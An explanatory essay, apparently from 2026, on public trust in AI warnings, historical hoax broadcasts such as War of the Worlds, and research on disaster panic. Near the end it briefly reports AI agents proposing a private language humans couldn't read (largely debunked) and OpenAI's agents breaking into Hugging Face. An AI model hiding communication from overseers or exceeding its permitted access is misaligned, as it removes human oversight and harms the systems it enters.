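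Something similar happened in France before the heat wave of 2003. The government had played down the risk, and CapHaz-Net's *Risk perception and natural hazards* (2010), a review by another European research project, cites high trust in experts and health officials as one reason the public was not worried. It sums up the common attitude as "until they warn me I don't have to worry". People with this attitude take official silence as a sign that they are safe, which is reliable only if officials are watching for the right danger.

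In the Italian city of L'Aquila, officials reassured people. By the end of March 2009, residents had felt small tremors for months, and a local technician was frightening them by predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas. The government's civil protection agency called a meeting of leading seismologists and other experts in the city on 31 March. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, the agency's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were discharging energy. When the interviewer suggested that everyone might as well have a glass of wine, he agreed.

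The claim about energy was wrong, because it would take about 1,000 magnitude 4 earthquakes to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6. Early on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck while most people were asleep, and 309 people died.

Many local families customarily spent the night outside, in a car or a square, after a strong tremor. *Scientists on trial* (Hall, 2011) describes the experience of Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon whose father had always taken the family out. When tremors struck on the night of 5 April, Vittorini's family discussed leaving, but they had heard the reassurances and stayed. His wife and daughter died. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter. Two years later an appeal court cleared the experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence from six years to two.

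Nobody knows how many of the dead would have been outdoors without the reassurance. The relatives who said it had kept people inside were remembering a decision that had ended terribly, which may have affected their accounts, and after months of tremors some families would have stayed in bed anyway. Still, the case shows that the effect of trust on safety depends on whether officials are right. People who trusted officials were safer in the pandemic, but when officials are wrong, the residents who trust them most are the most likely to stay indoors.

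### Whom people trust about AI

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 45 per cent of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 per cent answered "not so much", 21 per cent had some trust and 3 per cent had a lot. In the same poll, 86 per cent wanted to require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down.

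Other surveys also show distrust of companies over AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27 per cent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30 to 20 per cent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent. Trust among Republicans, the most trusting political group, fell from 41 to 35 per cent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

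Americans want the government to step in on AI, but they don't necessarily trust it. In a mid-September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own and preferred companies and government to do it together. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the same poll, 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party was better on the issue.

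People trust scientists much more. Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (2024) found that 76 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reported average trust of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5 among nearly 72,000 people. Respondents were surer of scientists' competence than of their motives: 78 per cent thought scientists were qualified, but only 57 per cent thought most of them were honest, and 56 per cent thought they cared about people's well-being.

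None of these surveys measured whether people see AI researchers as scientists or as company employees. Geoffrey Hinton has a Nobel Prize and no longer works for Google, so people can easily see him as a scientist. Jacob Coxon was both a scientist and a company employee until the week of his warning. An AI chief executive who gives the same warning speaks for a group that three-quarters of Americans distrust, even if he has a doctorate.

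Trust in governments to regulate AI varies a great deal between countries. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 55 per cent trusted their own government, 53 per cent the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws together surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

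The pandemic and flood studies suggest that greater trust in government could both help and harm. If a Southeast Asian government told people to switch off certain devices, more of them might do it than in the United States. But if it said there was nothing to worry about, more of them might believe that too, as people did in L'Aquila. Americans may not trust one another enough to make up for their lower trust in government, as only about a third say that most people can be trusted. All of this is inferred from other hazards.

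### Sincere warning or marketing?

Coxon's post included the sentence "This is not a marketing stunt", answering an objection that had been common for months. In April 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his fear of a "serious employment crisis" just after the company had announced a model so powerful that only selected partners could use it. Sam Altman, the head of its rival OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Soon afterwards OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to it, according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*.

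The case for believing the insiders is that they are speaking against their own interests. Sellers usually exaggerate the merits of their products, so one who says his product might kill the customer deserves more attention than one who says it is safe. The newsletter Big Technology argues that if the September warnings were marketing, they were a massive failure, because politicians responded by calling for hearings and pauses just when AI companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to go public. Coxon also seems to have given up money by leaving, since his Anthropic shares reportedly won't vest.

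The media scholar Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that even a sincere warning about AI can work as advertising, "intentional or not". Investors want to fund the most powerful technology in history, and the warning that AI could end civilisation makes it sound that powerful. It also makes it easier to believe that AI can handle everyday tasks such as office email. Prominent figures issued a similar warning in an open letter in March 2023, and AI companies have since attracted hundreds of billions of dollars. The money may have come despite the letter, but the letter clearly didn't scare investors away.

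Part of this disagreement is about which audience the warnings reach. Fast Company cites an NBC poll from March 2026 in which 57 per cent said that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and thinks the companies' own talk of danger is one reason for such results. Such talk is bad marketing to members of the public choosing a chatbot, but it may be good marketing to investment funds. Anthropic raised 30 billion dollars in February 2026, at a valuation of 380 billion, while Amodei was arguing that careful companies should build powerful AI before careless ones do. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who sees fundraising, self-justification, a wish for attention and a little ego among the motives for the chief executives' warnings. The article also allows that they could simply be honest.

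Dowling's motives fit a chief executive better than a researcher who resigns. But whistleblowers can benefit too. Big Technology mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though it adds that these don't make the warnings wrong. Some people who give warnings still work for the companies. One Anthropic employee, in a post after Coxon's, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". A sceptic could fairly read that as publicity for the company.

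Another theory is that the companies want regulation because it would hurt their competitors. This is known as *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, argues that Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI and stood to gain from rules that would shut out rivals, especially those that give their models away. It calls the resignation "an op" and points out that the first groups to repost Coxon's message received money from a donor who had also invested in Anthropic.

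The evidence for a plot is weak. Campaigners who already agree with one another often share donors and repost quickly, and Coxon told Fox News that he had not coordinated his resignation with anyone. He also accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would apply to Anthropic as well as its rivals. The more general worry that rules favor large companies is stronger, because large companies can often afford to comply with rules that small ones can't, whatever the motives of the person who asked for them. The Daily Wire itself concludes that the concerns deserve serious attention even if the people raising them have bad motives.

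Ball instead objects to journalists' assumption that the people who make a technology must know best what it will do. He argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of geniuses whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and that warning that the inventions are too dangerous to control supports the myth. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who complains about how the news coverage decided who counted as an expert. Critics of this kind often add that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Public opinion gives that claim only limited support. In the Quinnipiac poll, after three weeks of headlines about extinction, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. The poll doesn't show whether politicians and editors were distracted.

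### Why sincerity doesn't settle it

A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that people would be less likely to give it if there were no danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is serious, and that insiders would speak out in 60 per cent of cases if it were and 10 per cent if it were not. After hearing a warning, she should raise her estimate to 60 per cent, because 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and 0.12 is 60 per cent of the total. If she thinks commercial motives would lead insiders to speak out half the time even without serious danger, her estimate should rise only to about 23 per cent.

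If the insiders would warn just as often whether or not AI was dangerous, the listener's estimate should stay at 20 per cent. So even proof that the warnings were marketing would not be evidence that AI is safe. The listener would have learned nothing from the warnings and would have to look for evidence elsewhere.

Sincere warnings can also be wrong. Anthropic has a reputation for working on safety, and Coxon had joined it from OpenAI for that reason, so its staff probably include many people who were worried before they arrived. Their fear is weaker evidence of danger than that of a researcher who became worried because of something he saw at work. Insiders also know a great deal about current models but have never seen the future ones they fear. Big Technology accepts that many in Silicon Valley are sincere, but it calls their percentages guesswork about what could happen after years of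 further development.

The widely reported surveys of September 2026 asked whether people trusted AI companies and whether they feared AI, but not whether they thought those warning about AI were sincere. The closest result is from a Politico poll that month, in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' claims that the technology could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). But a respondent could accept the claim because she thinks the leaders are honest, because she already believed it, or because she thinks they are reckless enough to cause such a disaster.

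The last possibility would explain how most Americans can distrust AI leaders and still believe what they say about the danger. Twyman and colleagues found that people give more weight to advice from those who share their values. People who think AI executives put profit before safety share a value with a researcher who resigns and accuses those executives of "gambling with our lives". Distrust of the companies would then make Coxon more persuasive, but it would also make the marketing theory more persuasive to anyone who still associated him with Anthropic.

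## How broadcasts have frightened or failed to move their audiences

Hawaii's missile alert was a mistake, but broadcasters have also frightened people with fictional emergencies, often unintentionally. The best-known example is Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds*, which moved the Martian landing in H. G. Wells's novel from England to New Jersey. Much of the popular belief that crowds flee when they hear such news comes from reports of how its listeners reacted.

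### The Martian broadcast of 1938

CBS broadcast the play live at eight in the evening on Sunday 30 October 1938. An announcer introduced it as a drama by Welles's company, the Mercury Theatre, and a weather report and dance music from a hotel followed. Bulletins interrupted the music to report explosions on Mars. Soon a reporter at Grovers Mill, New Jersey, described a creature that climbed out of a metal cylinder and burned the police with a heat ray, until his line went dead. Over the next half-hour listeners heard a militia captain, a cabinet secretary, a gun crew, a doomed bomber pilot and finally an announcer on a New York rooftop, who coughed in the poison smoke and fell silent. CBS reminded listeners that this was a play only after that, about 40 minutes in. The rest was an ordinary drama about a survivor.

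Welles's company mainly wanted to avoid a dull show. For his Smithsonian magazine article *The Infamous “War of the Worlds” Radio Broadcast Was a Magnificent Fluke*, the historian A. Brad Schwartz compared the surviving drafts of the script. He found that the writer, Howard Koch, had tried to give up on adapting the novel after three days. His colleagues decided that only the bulletins were worth saving. They lengthened them and cut a mention of "last night's massacre", which would have shown listeners that the story covered several days. The actor playing the reporter prepared by listening repeatedly to a recording of an announcer who had watched the airship *Hindenburg* burn. Welles gave the part of the cabinet secretary to a man who could imitate President Roosevelt.

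The longer bulletins had a side effect that nobody seems to have noticed. Listeners expected a play to pause at half past the hour so that the station could identify itself, whereas breaking news ran on. The pause came about ten minutes late, so a doubtful listener who waited for it at 8.30 had one more reason to believe the invasion was real.

### Cantril's study of the listeners

Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton University, published *The Invasion from Mars* in 1940, and it became a standard textbook reference. Cantril got the credit, but in *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars*, Pooley and Socolow (2013) show from archives that two women on the project, Herta Herzog and Hazel Gaudet, did much of the intellectual work. Herzog interviewed frightened listeners within weeks of the broadcast and apparently came up with the book's most useful idea, which she called "checking up".

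Potter's *“Jitterbugs” and “Crack-pots”* (2003) reports that the researchers interviewed 135 people at length, including 100 they already knew had been upset. They also used two larger surveys. The first, for CBS, covered 920 people who had heard the programme and used a questionnaire that CBS researcher Frank Stanton wrote on the night of the broadcast. The second was a national poll by George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion, which compiled its report six weeks later. From this material the team estimated that 6 million people heard the play, 1.7 million took it for news and 1.2 million were frightened, according to *Radio*, Time's review of the book.

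People who tuned in to the play late were much more likely than the rest to think they were hearing news. They made up 42 per cent of listeners in the CBS survey and 61 per cent in the Gallup poll. An excerpt from the research in the trade magazine Broadcasting (1940) describes 54 people who heard the programme from the beginning and still believed it. Of these, 33 thought that a real bulletin had interrupted the play they had tuned in for. This was a sensible guess, because a month earlier the networks had repeatedly interrupted programmes with news of the Munich crisis, when Europe nearly went to war over Czechoslovakia.

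In his 1940 review of *The Invasion from Mars*, George Orwell pointed out that listeners frightened by the 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds* had to believe both that the play was a news bulletin and that news bulletins are true. He was astonished that so few had tested either belief. Of 250 listeners who took the play for news, over a third made no attempt to check it.

Cantril separated these listeners from three other kinds. Some noticed that the story itself made no sense, for instance because the army had crossed the state in minutes. Others checked outside evidence, such as the newspaper's programme listing, and learned the truth. A third group checked outside evidence but still believed the broadcast. One woman in this group saw a street full of cars and concluded that everyone was fleeing, while another listener saw an empty street and concluded that the Martians had destroyed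 the roads. A husband in Time's review tuned to a station that was playing music, to prove to his wife that nothing was wrong. She replied that Nero had fiddled while Rome burned. The police in Maplewood, New Jersey, could not help callers either. They said, "We know as much as you do," and advised them to keep listening to the radio.

Milling, the search for confirmation that delayed people in Hawaii, doesn't reliably expose a false alarm. It works when a person finds something that would look different if the alarm were true. Seeing an empty street didn't help someone who would have explained either an empty or a busy street as consistent with the alarm.

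Among listeners who at first believed the play, those who had been to college were twice as likely to work out that it was fiction as those with only a grade-school education. Cantril called the quality they shared "critical ability", but found that insecurity, fatalism and fear of war could overwhelm it. Jenkins (1940), in *Review of: The Invasion from Mars*, described the frightened listeners as those who had failed to check adequately, and added that no single variable explained why. A student driving back to college turned round to rescue his girlfriend and covered 45 miles in 35 minutes. One listener, who expected fascists to take over the world, felt some pleasure at the thought that the human race would end first.

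These interviews are a valuable record of how frightened people reasoned. They are almost no help in estimating how common such people were, because the researchers mostly sought out people who had been frightened, and looked mainly near Princeton.

### The case against the newspapers

Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in Slate (2013) that the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play "The War of the Worlds" was "so tiny as to be practically immeasurable". On the night of the broadcast, the C. E. Hooper ratings company telephoned 5,000 households to ask what they were listening to. Only 2 per cent named the Welles play or something like it, and nobody said they were listening to a news broadcast. Most radio listeners were hearing a ventriloquist on NBC, and some CBS stations, including Boston's, didn't carry the play at all.

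A smaller poll had a similar result. When calls began coming in to the Long Island Daily Press, its staff phoned 50 people. Four had the play on, and none of the four was upset, according to the Star Tribune's *'War of the Worlds'*.

Pooley and Socolow think newspapers exaggerated the panic because radio had been taking their advertising, and a panic would show that broadcasters couldn't be trusted with news. The Library of Congress (2016) also mentions the theory that the press wanted to discredit radio, but this is hard to prove because editors with no grudge against radio might have printed the same headlines to get a good story. The New York Daily News put the panic on its front page a few hours after its own radio editor had driven through deserted streets to CBS. Reports of suicides and deaths have not held up. Cantril's researchers asked six New York hospitals, and none had a record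 of a patient admitted because of the broadcast.

The criticism of Cantril's numbers is stronger. The Gallup poll took place after newspapers had made the panic famous, so some people may have remembered hearing a programme they had missed. Cantril admitted that the poll's audience estimate was more than twice as large as any other, but he preferred it because the poll reached small towns and homes without telephones. He also counted among the frightened people who said that the play had "disturbed" or "excited" them, which are normal reactions to a thriller.

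The best evidence of how many people fled the *War of the Worlds* broadcast comes from Schwartz, who read 1,974 surviving letters about it. According to *Fake News and False Memories*, Socolow's review of Schwartz's book in *Reason*, six writers said they had fled their homes and at least 13 more had been ready to. Many others wrote to complain about how gullible their fellow Americans were. People who felt foolish may not have written at all, so the true number is higher than six, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to match the scenes in the newspapers. *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* (Pooley and Socolow, 2018) estimates that, on a generous reading, fewer than 50 people nationwide fled outside.

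Pooley and Socolow's claim in Slate that "almost nobody was fooled" goes too far, though, because many people were worried enough to call the police. Potter reports an estimate that New York's police headquarters received more than 2,000 calls within 15 minutes, and *The New York Times* counted 875 to its switchboard. The city manager of Trenton, New Jersey, complained that calls had crippled police communications for about three hours.

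Two per cent of a population of about 130 million is roughly 2.6 million listeners. If Cantril's proportions were right even though his totals were too high, about 700,000 of them took the play for news and about 500,000 were frightened. But the Hooper survey casts doubt on those proportions too. It found about 100 households listening to Welles. On Cantril's figures, more than a quarter of them should have said they were listening to news, but none did. Some calls may have come before the Martians landed, and homes with telephones were richer and probably better educated than average, but the gap is still large.

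Cantril was therefore probably right that a sizeable number of people were fooled for a while, and he was right about why, but the newspapers were wrong about what those people did. Most listeners were not frightened, as Schwartz told Michigan Public (2015), and many who were frightened looked outside, turned the dial or rang somebody. Potter writes that at least a million people were "scared into some sort of action", but that can include looking out of a window.

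Orwell understood the study to show that most of the deceived listeners had believed in Martians, but other accounts of it put the figure below a third and say that most of the rest imagined a German attack or a natural disaster. According to a press report of the time in *War of the Worlds newspaper accounts*, callers asked whether they would be safer from gas in the cellar or on the roof. They had replaced an unfamiliar enemy with the one they had been reading about for months. If people heard that AI systems had seized the power grid, many might similarly conclude that a foreign government had done it.

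### Later hoaxes, from Quito to Tbilisi

In February 1949 Radio Quito, in the capital of Ecuador, broke into a music programme to report that Martians had landed on the edge of the city. Actors imitated well-known officials, and the script used local place names. People poured into the streets. When the station admitted that the story was fiction, a crowd attacked the building, which it shared with the newspaper *El Comercio*, and set it on fire with staff inside. Part of the police and army had already left town to fight the Martians. *The New York Times* reported 15 deaths from the fire, and other accounts range from six to 20.

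The BBC's *Ghostwatch*, shown on Halloween night in 1992, posed as a live investigation of a haunted house in London. Stephen Volk had scripted it, and the BBC had recorded it months before. But familiar presenters played themselves, led by the chat-show host Michael Parkinson, and the phone number on the screen was one the BBC used for real call-in shows. Callers who got through heard a message explaining that the programme was a drama, but many heard only an engaged tone. About 11 million people watched. Many viewers complained, and doctors later described in the *British Medical Journal* two ten-year-old boys with symptoms of post-traumatic stress. An 18-year-old with learning difficulties killed himself five days after the broadcast, and his parents blamed the programme. The broadcasting standards regulator eventually criticised the BBC for deliberately cultivating a sense of menace.

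On 13 December 2006 RTBF, the public broadcaster for French-speaking Belgium, interrupted its evening schedule with a special bulletin. Its usual newsreader announced that Flanders, the Dutch-speaking half of the country, had declared independence and that the king had left. The bulletin showed reporters outside the palace and a tram apparently stuck at the new border. Thousands of viewers telephoned. After about half an hour the minister responsible for broadcasting made RTBF display a caption saying the bulletin was fiction. In a poll afterwards, about nine in ten viewers said they had believed it at first. Politicians were furious. The producers said they had wanted to start a debate about the country's future. Belgians discussed little else for several days, but much of the discussion was about RTBF rather than the country's future.

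In March 2010, Georgia's Imedi television reported that Russian tanks were advancing on the capital, Tbilisi, and that the president was dead. Russia had invaded Georgia only 19 months earlier, and Imedi used footage from that war. A presenter said at the start that the report was a simulation of what might happen, but no caption repeated this while it ran. Mobile phone networks jammed, and emergency services received a surge of calls. Protesters gathered outside the station that night. Many accused the government of being behind the report, because an ally of the president ran the channel and the story cast opposition politicians as collaborators.

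These broadcasts all copied live news, and those in Britain, Belgium and Georgia used presenters whom viewers already trusted. In 1938 and 2010, people who missed the first minutes also missed the only warning they would get for some time that the events weren't real. Even a single sentence presented as news can frighten people. Time's review of Cantril's book describes a Philadelphia station that, on the eve of April Fool's Day in 1940, followed the news with a telegram in which scientists predicted that the world would end at three the next afternoon. The telegram was a planetarium's publicity for a show, but the station didn't say so, and the city had jammed switchboards and what Time calls "a minor panic".

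Existing fear of the threat helped the 1938 *War of the Worlds* broadcast and the fake news reports in Belgium and Georgia frighten people, as all three exaggerated something already in the news. Such fear can't be essential, because *Ghostwatch* frightened viewers in Britain in 1992, when few people were worried about ghosts.

It also matters whether people can check a second source, though one is usually available. In 1938 other stations were playing music, and in 2006 Belgians could have switched to a Flemish channel. But in several cases, including Hawaii, the telephones failed.

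Audiences are often angry when they learn the truth, but not as universally as Quito suggests. Of 1,770 people who wrote to the main CBS station about Welles, 1,086 praised the programme, according to Potter, and about 40 per cent of the letters to the government regulator supported it. The regulator didn't punish anyone. Where people are when they find out may matter. American listeners were at home, while those in Quito were already in the streets together, within reach of the station's building.

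This evidence comes from broadcasts that became notorious, so it can't show how often broadcasts with the same features cause no alarm. In the 1930s, for example, Americans regularly heard *The March of Time*, a programme in which actors, sometimes including Welles, impersonated public figures in dramatised news. No one is recorded as having fled their home because of it.

### Films that nobody mistook for news

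The warnings about AI in September 2026 were more like arguments than like Welles's bulletins, so a better comparison is a film that frightens people about a real danger without pretending that it has arrived. The most closely studied example is *The Day After*, which the American network ABC showed on 20 November 1983. It follows people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, before and after a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. About 100 million people watched it, after weeks of publicity and controversy. The film ended with text saying that a real attack would probably be worse.

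Both supporters and opponents of President Reagan's nuclear policy expected the film *The Day After* to shift public opinion, and several groups of researchers questioned people before and after it. *Before and After The Day After* (Adams and colleagues, 1986), a national telephone survey, found little change in what Americans thought about arms control, the defence budget or the likelihood of war. French and Van Hoorn (1986) titled their article on this puzzle *Half a Nation Saw Nuclear War and Nobody Blinked?* For *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985), Feldman and Sigelman interviewed the same people twice, which makes it easier to separate the film's effect from the opinions that led people to watch it. They found the clearest effects on how much people thought and worried about nuclear war, while views on policy changed much less.

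One reason is that few viewers needed persuading that nuclear war would be dreadful. They disagreed about how to prevent it, and the film took no position on that, so viewers could conclude that the United States needed more missiles to deter an attack or that it needed fewer. Surveys taken within days would also miss any slow effect, and an effect on a few powerful people might matter more than a small shift among millions. President Reagan saw the film early and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles. Some writers connect the treaty to the film, but Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and a new Soviet leader had made the treaty possible.

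The pattern of more worry and unchanged opinions fits the theory of *agenda setting*, which holds that news coverage influences which issues people think are important more than what they think about them. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested this during the 1968 presidential election. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues, and compared the answers with how much coverage each issue got in the news media that reached the town. The two rankings matched closely, with a correlation above 0.9.

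A correlation can't show which came first, since editors might have been following their readers. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) tested this experimentally in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*. For several days they showed residents of New Haven, Connecticut, television news that they had secretly edited. People whose version contained extra stories about weak American defences came to rate defence as a more important problem, while a comparison group did not. So coverage can make an issue seem more important to viewers. In an ordinary week, however, an AI story competes with every other story, and it keeps its advantage only as long as editors keep running it.

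*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which reached American cinemas in March 2026, is the nearest thing AI has had to *The Day After*. An "apocaloptimist" accepts both the danger and the promise of AI. The co-director Daniel Roher, who was expecting his first child, asks whether the world will be fit for the baby. He hears from researchers who expect disaster, then enthusiasts, then the chief executives of leading AI companies. Reviews were largely favourable, though some critics thought he had let the executives off lightly.

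Reviews of the AI documentary are poor evidence of how the public responded to it. *The Day After* aired free on television on a Sunday night and reached many people with no particular interest in nuclear policy, whereas a documentary in cinemas mostly attracts people who already care enough to buy a ticket. The documentary also gives viewers both sides and leaves them to decide, so the 1983 studies would suggest that most came out thinking more about AI but wanting roughly the same policies as before.

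### How a small event becomes a large story

Perhaps a few dozen people fled during the 1938 *War of the Worlds* broadcast, but the episode led to national headlines, demands for censorship and decades of textbook chapters. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and colleagues, proposes a general explanation for why some hazards that experts consider minor cause an uproar while others that kill many people cause little concern.

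In their framework, an event sends out signals that pass through "amplification stations", such as scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners or a friend on the phone. Each station selects some details, drops others, adds an interpretation and passes on the result. People then respond to the version they received, and their responses have effects of their own, such as new laws, lawsuits or falling house prices. These effects spread like ripples and can reach people who had nothing to do with the original event. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 had no immediate victims, yet it brought expensive new rules for the whole American nuclear industry.

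Stations can also weaken a signal. Radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, causes many lung cancers but has rarely worried people much. Nobody is to blame for it, it involves no dramatic event, and each death looks like any other from lung cancer.

Alarm about the Martian broadcast spread quickly. Frightened people rang newspapers, and by 8.48 p.m., while the play was still on the air, the Associated Press was sending editors a note about it. Reporters treated the volume of calls as a sign of panic, though calling a newspaper is a fairly calm way to respond to worry. People then wrote to the regulator about the headlines, and Cantril's grant proposal described the panic as an almost unparalleled source of data.

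The framework describes such episodes afterwards better than it predicts them, because it includes so many influences that some combination will fit any outcome. The word "amplification" also implies that the original signal had a correct size. That is reasonable for radon, because epidemiologists can estimate how many people it kills. There is no agreed estimate of the risk of an AI takeover, so people who disagree about whether the press has exaggerated it or played it down may only be disagreeing about how large the risk is.

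### Machine revolts that weren't

False reports about machines are easier to judge, because somebody usually knows what the machine did. In June 2017 Facebook researchers published *Deal or No Deal?*, an experiment in which chatbots learned to bargain over books, hats and balls. The researchers rewarded the bots for good deals, but in one version they didn't reward them for sticking to normal English. Two bots drifted into strings such as "to me to me to me", which apparently worked as well as anything else. The researchers changed the training because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people.

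At the end of July, news sites around the world reported that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language. Some suggested that the engineers had acted in alarm. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage irresponsible and explained that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI. The bots had stopped using ordinary English, and the researchers had ended that version of the experiment, but the retellings added motives for both the bots and the researchers.

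In January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht set up Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents could post, while humans watched. Within days people were sharing screenshots of agents founding a religion, proposing a private language that humans couldn't read and calling for the end of humanity. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said it was close to a science-fiction "takeoff", the point at which AI begins improving beyond human control.

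The story soon looked less alarming. The security company Wiz found that the site had left its database open, and that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents it claimed. Humans could also post as bots. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked into three of the most popular screenshots about secret communication. Two led back to people promoting messaging apps for AI agents, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. His institute is known for arguing that AI will probably kill everyone, so he had no obvious reason to play the story down.

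Although some of Moltbook was fake, many of its posts did come from AI agents, which had learned from human writing how robots in stories talk. The agents also had access to their owners' email and files, which was a real security problem. But the leaked database and careless permissions got much less attention than the robots' religion. Both stories spread mainly as entertainment. People shared the screenshots as funny or creepy, and there were no reports of anyone fleeing.

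Six months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By then readers could have learned from the two earlier episodes to dismiss headlines about bots conspiring behind their makers' backs, and this headline looked much the same. But this time OpenAI and Hugging Face both confirmed the story, which readers would discover only by reading past the headline.

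## Why mass panic is rare, and what happens instead

Newspapers exaggerated how many people fled during the 1938 Martian broadcast, and sociologists have found similar exaggeration in accounts of fires, air raids and plane crashes. People in these disasters are usually frightened, sometimes more than ever before, but most still queue for the exit, look for their families and help the people near them.

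### What survivors described

In *The Sociology of Panic* (2001), Enrico Quarantelli, a sociologist who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, distinguishes two meanings of "panic". Some writers mean extreme and groundless fear, an idea that goes back to the Greek god Pan, who was said to terrify people when nothing threatened them. Others mean flight in which people abandon even the strongest social rules, as when parents leave young children behind to save themselves. Disaster researchers accept that terror is common, but they find that it very rarely makes parents leave their children.

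The Center's researchers have spent decades interviewing people after floods, earthquakes and tornadoes. In *Panic*, Clarke (2002) quotes Quarantelli as saying that he would be hard pressed to cite more than "a very few marginal instances" of panic in nearly 700 field studies.

The sociologist Norris Johnson looked for panic in a 1977 fire that killed 165 people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky. About 1,200 people were in the club's Cabaret Room, which had three exits. When staff told them to leave, a handful went to the front entrance, met smoke and fire, and came back. The others filed calmly towards the two side exits, and all the deaths occurred near those doors. Once fire entered the room, some people screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but few tried to save themselves at other people's expense. Clarke blames the building's layout, and thinks more people would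 have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner.

Survivors often say there was panic even when they describe people helping each other. In 1999 an American Airlines jet ran off the runway at Little Rock, Arkansas, and caught fire, killing 11 of the 145 people aboard. One passenger told investigators that "panic set in". He then said that he and several other men had tried to widen a hole in the fuselage, and that he had let a flight attendant and six to eight passengers out ahead of him.

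In 1973 Swedish radio broadcast a fictional news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant that had sent radioactive clouds over the south of the country. Within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. Quarantelli reports that Karl Erik Rosengren and his colleagues then surveyed the audience systematically and found that fewer than 10 per cent had believed the story at all, fewer than 1 per cent had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

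The evidence is broad, but nobody has counted panics across a representative set of disasters, and Clarke admits there is no statistical proof that they are rare. Quarantelli's remark about 700 studies is an expert's summary of his own field. There are also exceptions. American researchers who studied the bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War found little chaos overall, but some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. Clarke (2003) writes in *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events* that panic is quite rare "at least in the United States", where much of the research took place.

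### Why strangers help one another

The simplest explanation is that people keep their everyday manners in an emergency. They still hold doors open for others in a fire, and colleagues who usually leave the office together evacuate together. Mawson (2005) adds that people under threat seek out familiar people and places. On the rare occasions when they run, they run towards what they know, even if it isn't safe.

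These accounts explain why a mother stays with her child, but they explain less well why a passenger risks his life for a stranger. *Everyone for themselves?* (Drury, Cocking and Reicher, 2009) explains this with *self-categorisation theory*, which holds that people sometimes think of themselves as individuals and sometimes as members of a group. When people think as group members, the interests of other members become partly their own, even if they don't know or like them. Shared danger can turn a crowd into such a group within minutes, because everyone in it now has the same problem.

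To test this, the researchers advertised in British national newspapers and interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies. These included the sinking of the cruise ship *Jupiter* in 1988, a hotel fire, and the 1989 crush at the Hillsborough football stadium, which killed 96 people by the count at the time. From the transcripts, the researchers identified 12 people who had clearly felt at one with the strangers around them and 9 who had not.

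Across all 21 interviews, people mentioned 48 instances of survivors helping others and 9 of survivors behaving selfishly. Of the 12 interviewees who felt united with the crowd, 11 described a shared sense of danger, compared with 6 of the other 9. Helping was common in both groups, but the united group reported more of it, with 34 instances (about 2.8 per person) compared with 14 (about 1.6 per person). Eight of the 12 said people had kept to everyday rules such as queuing, as did 3 of the 9.

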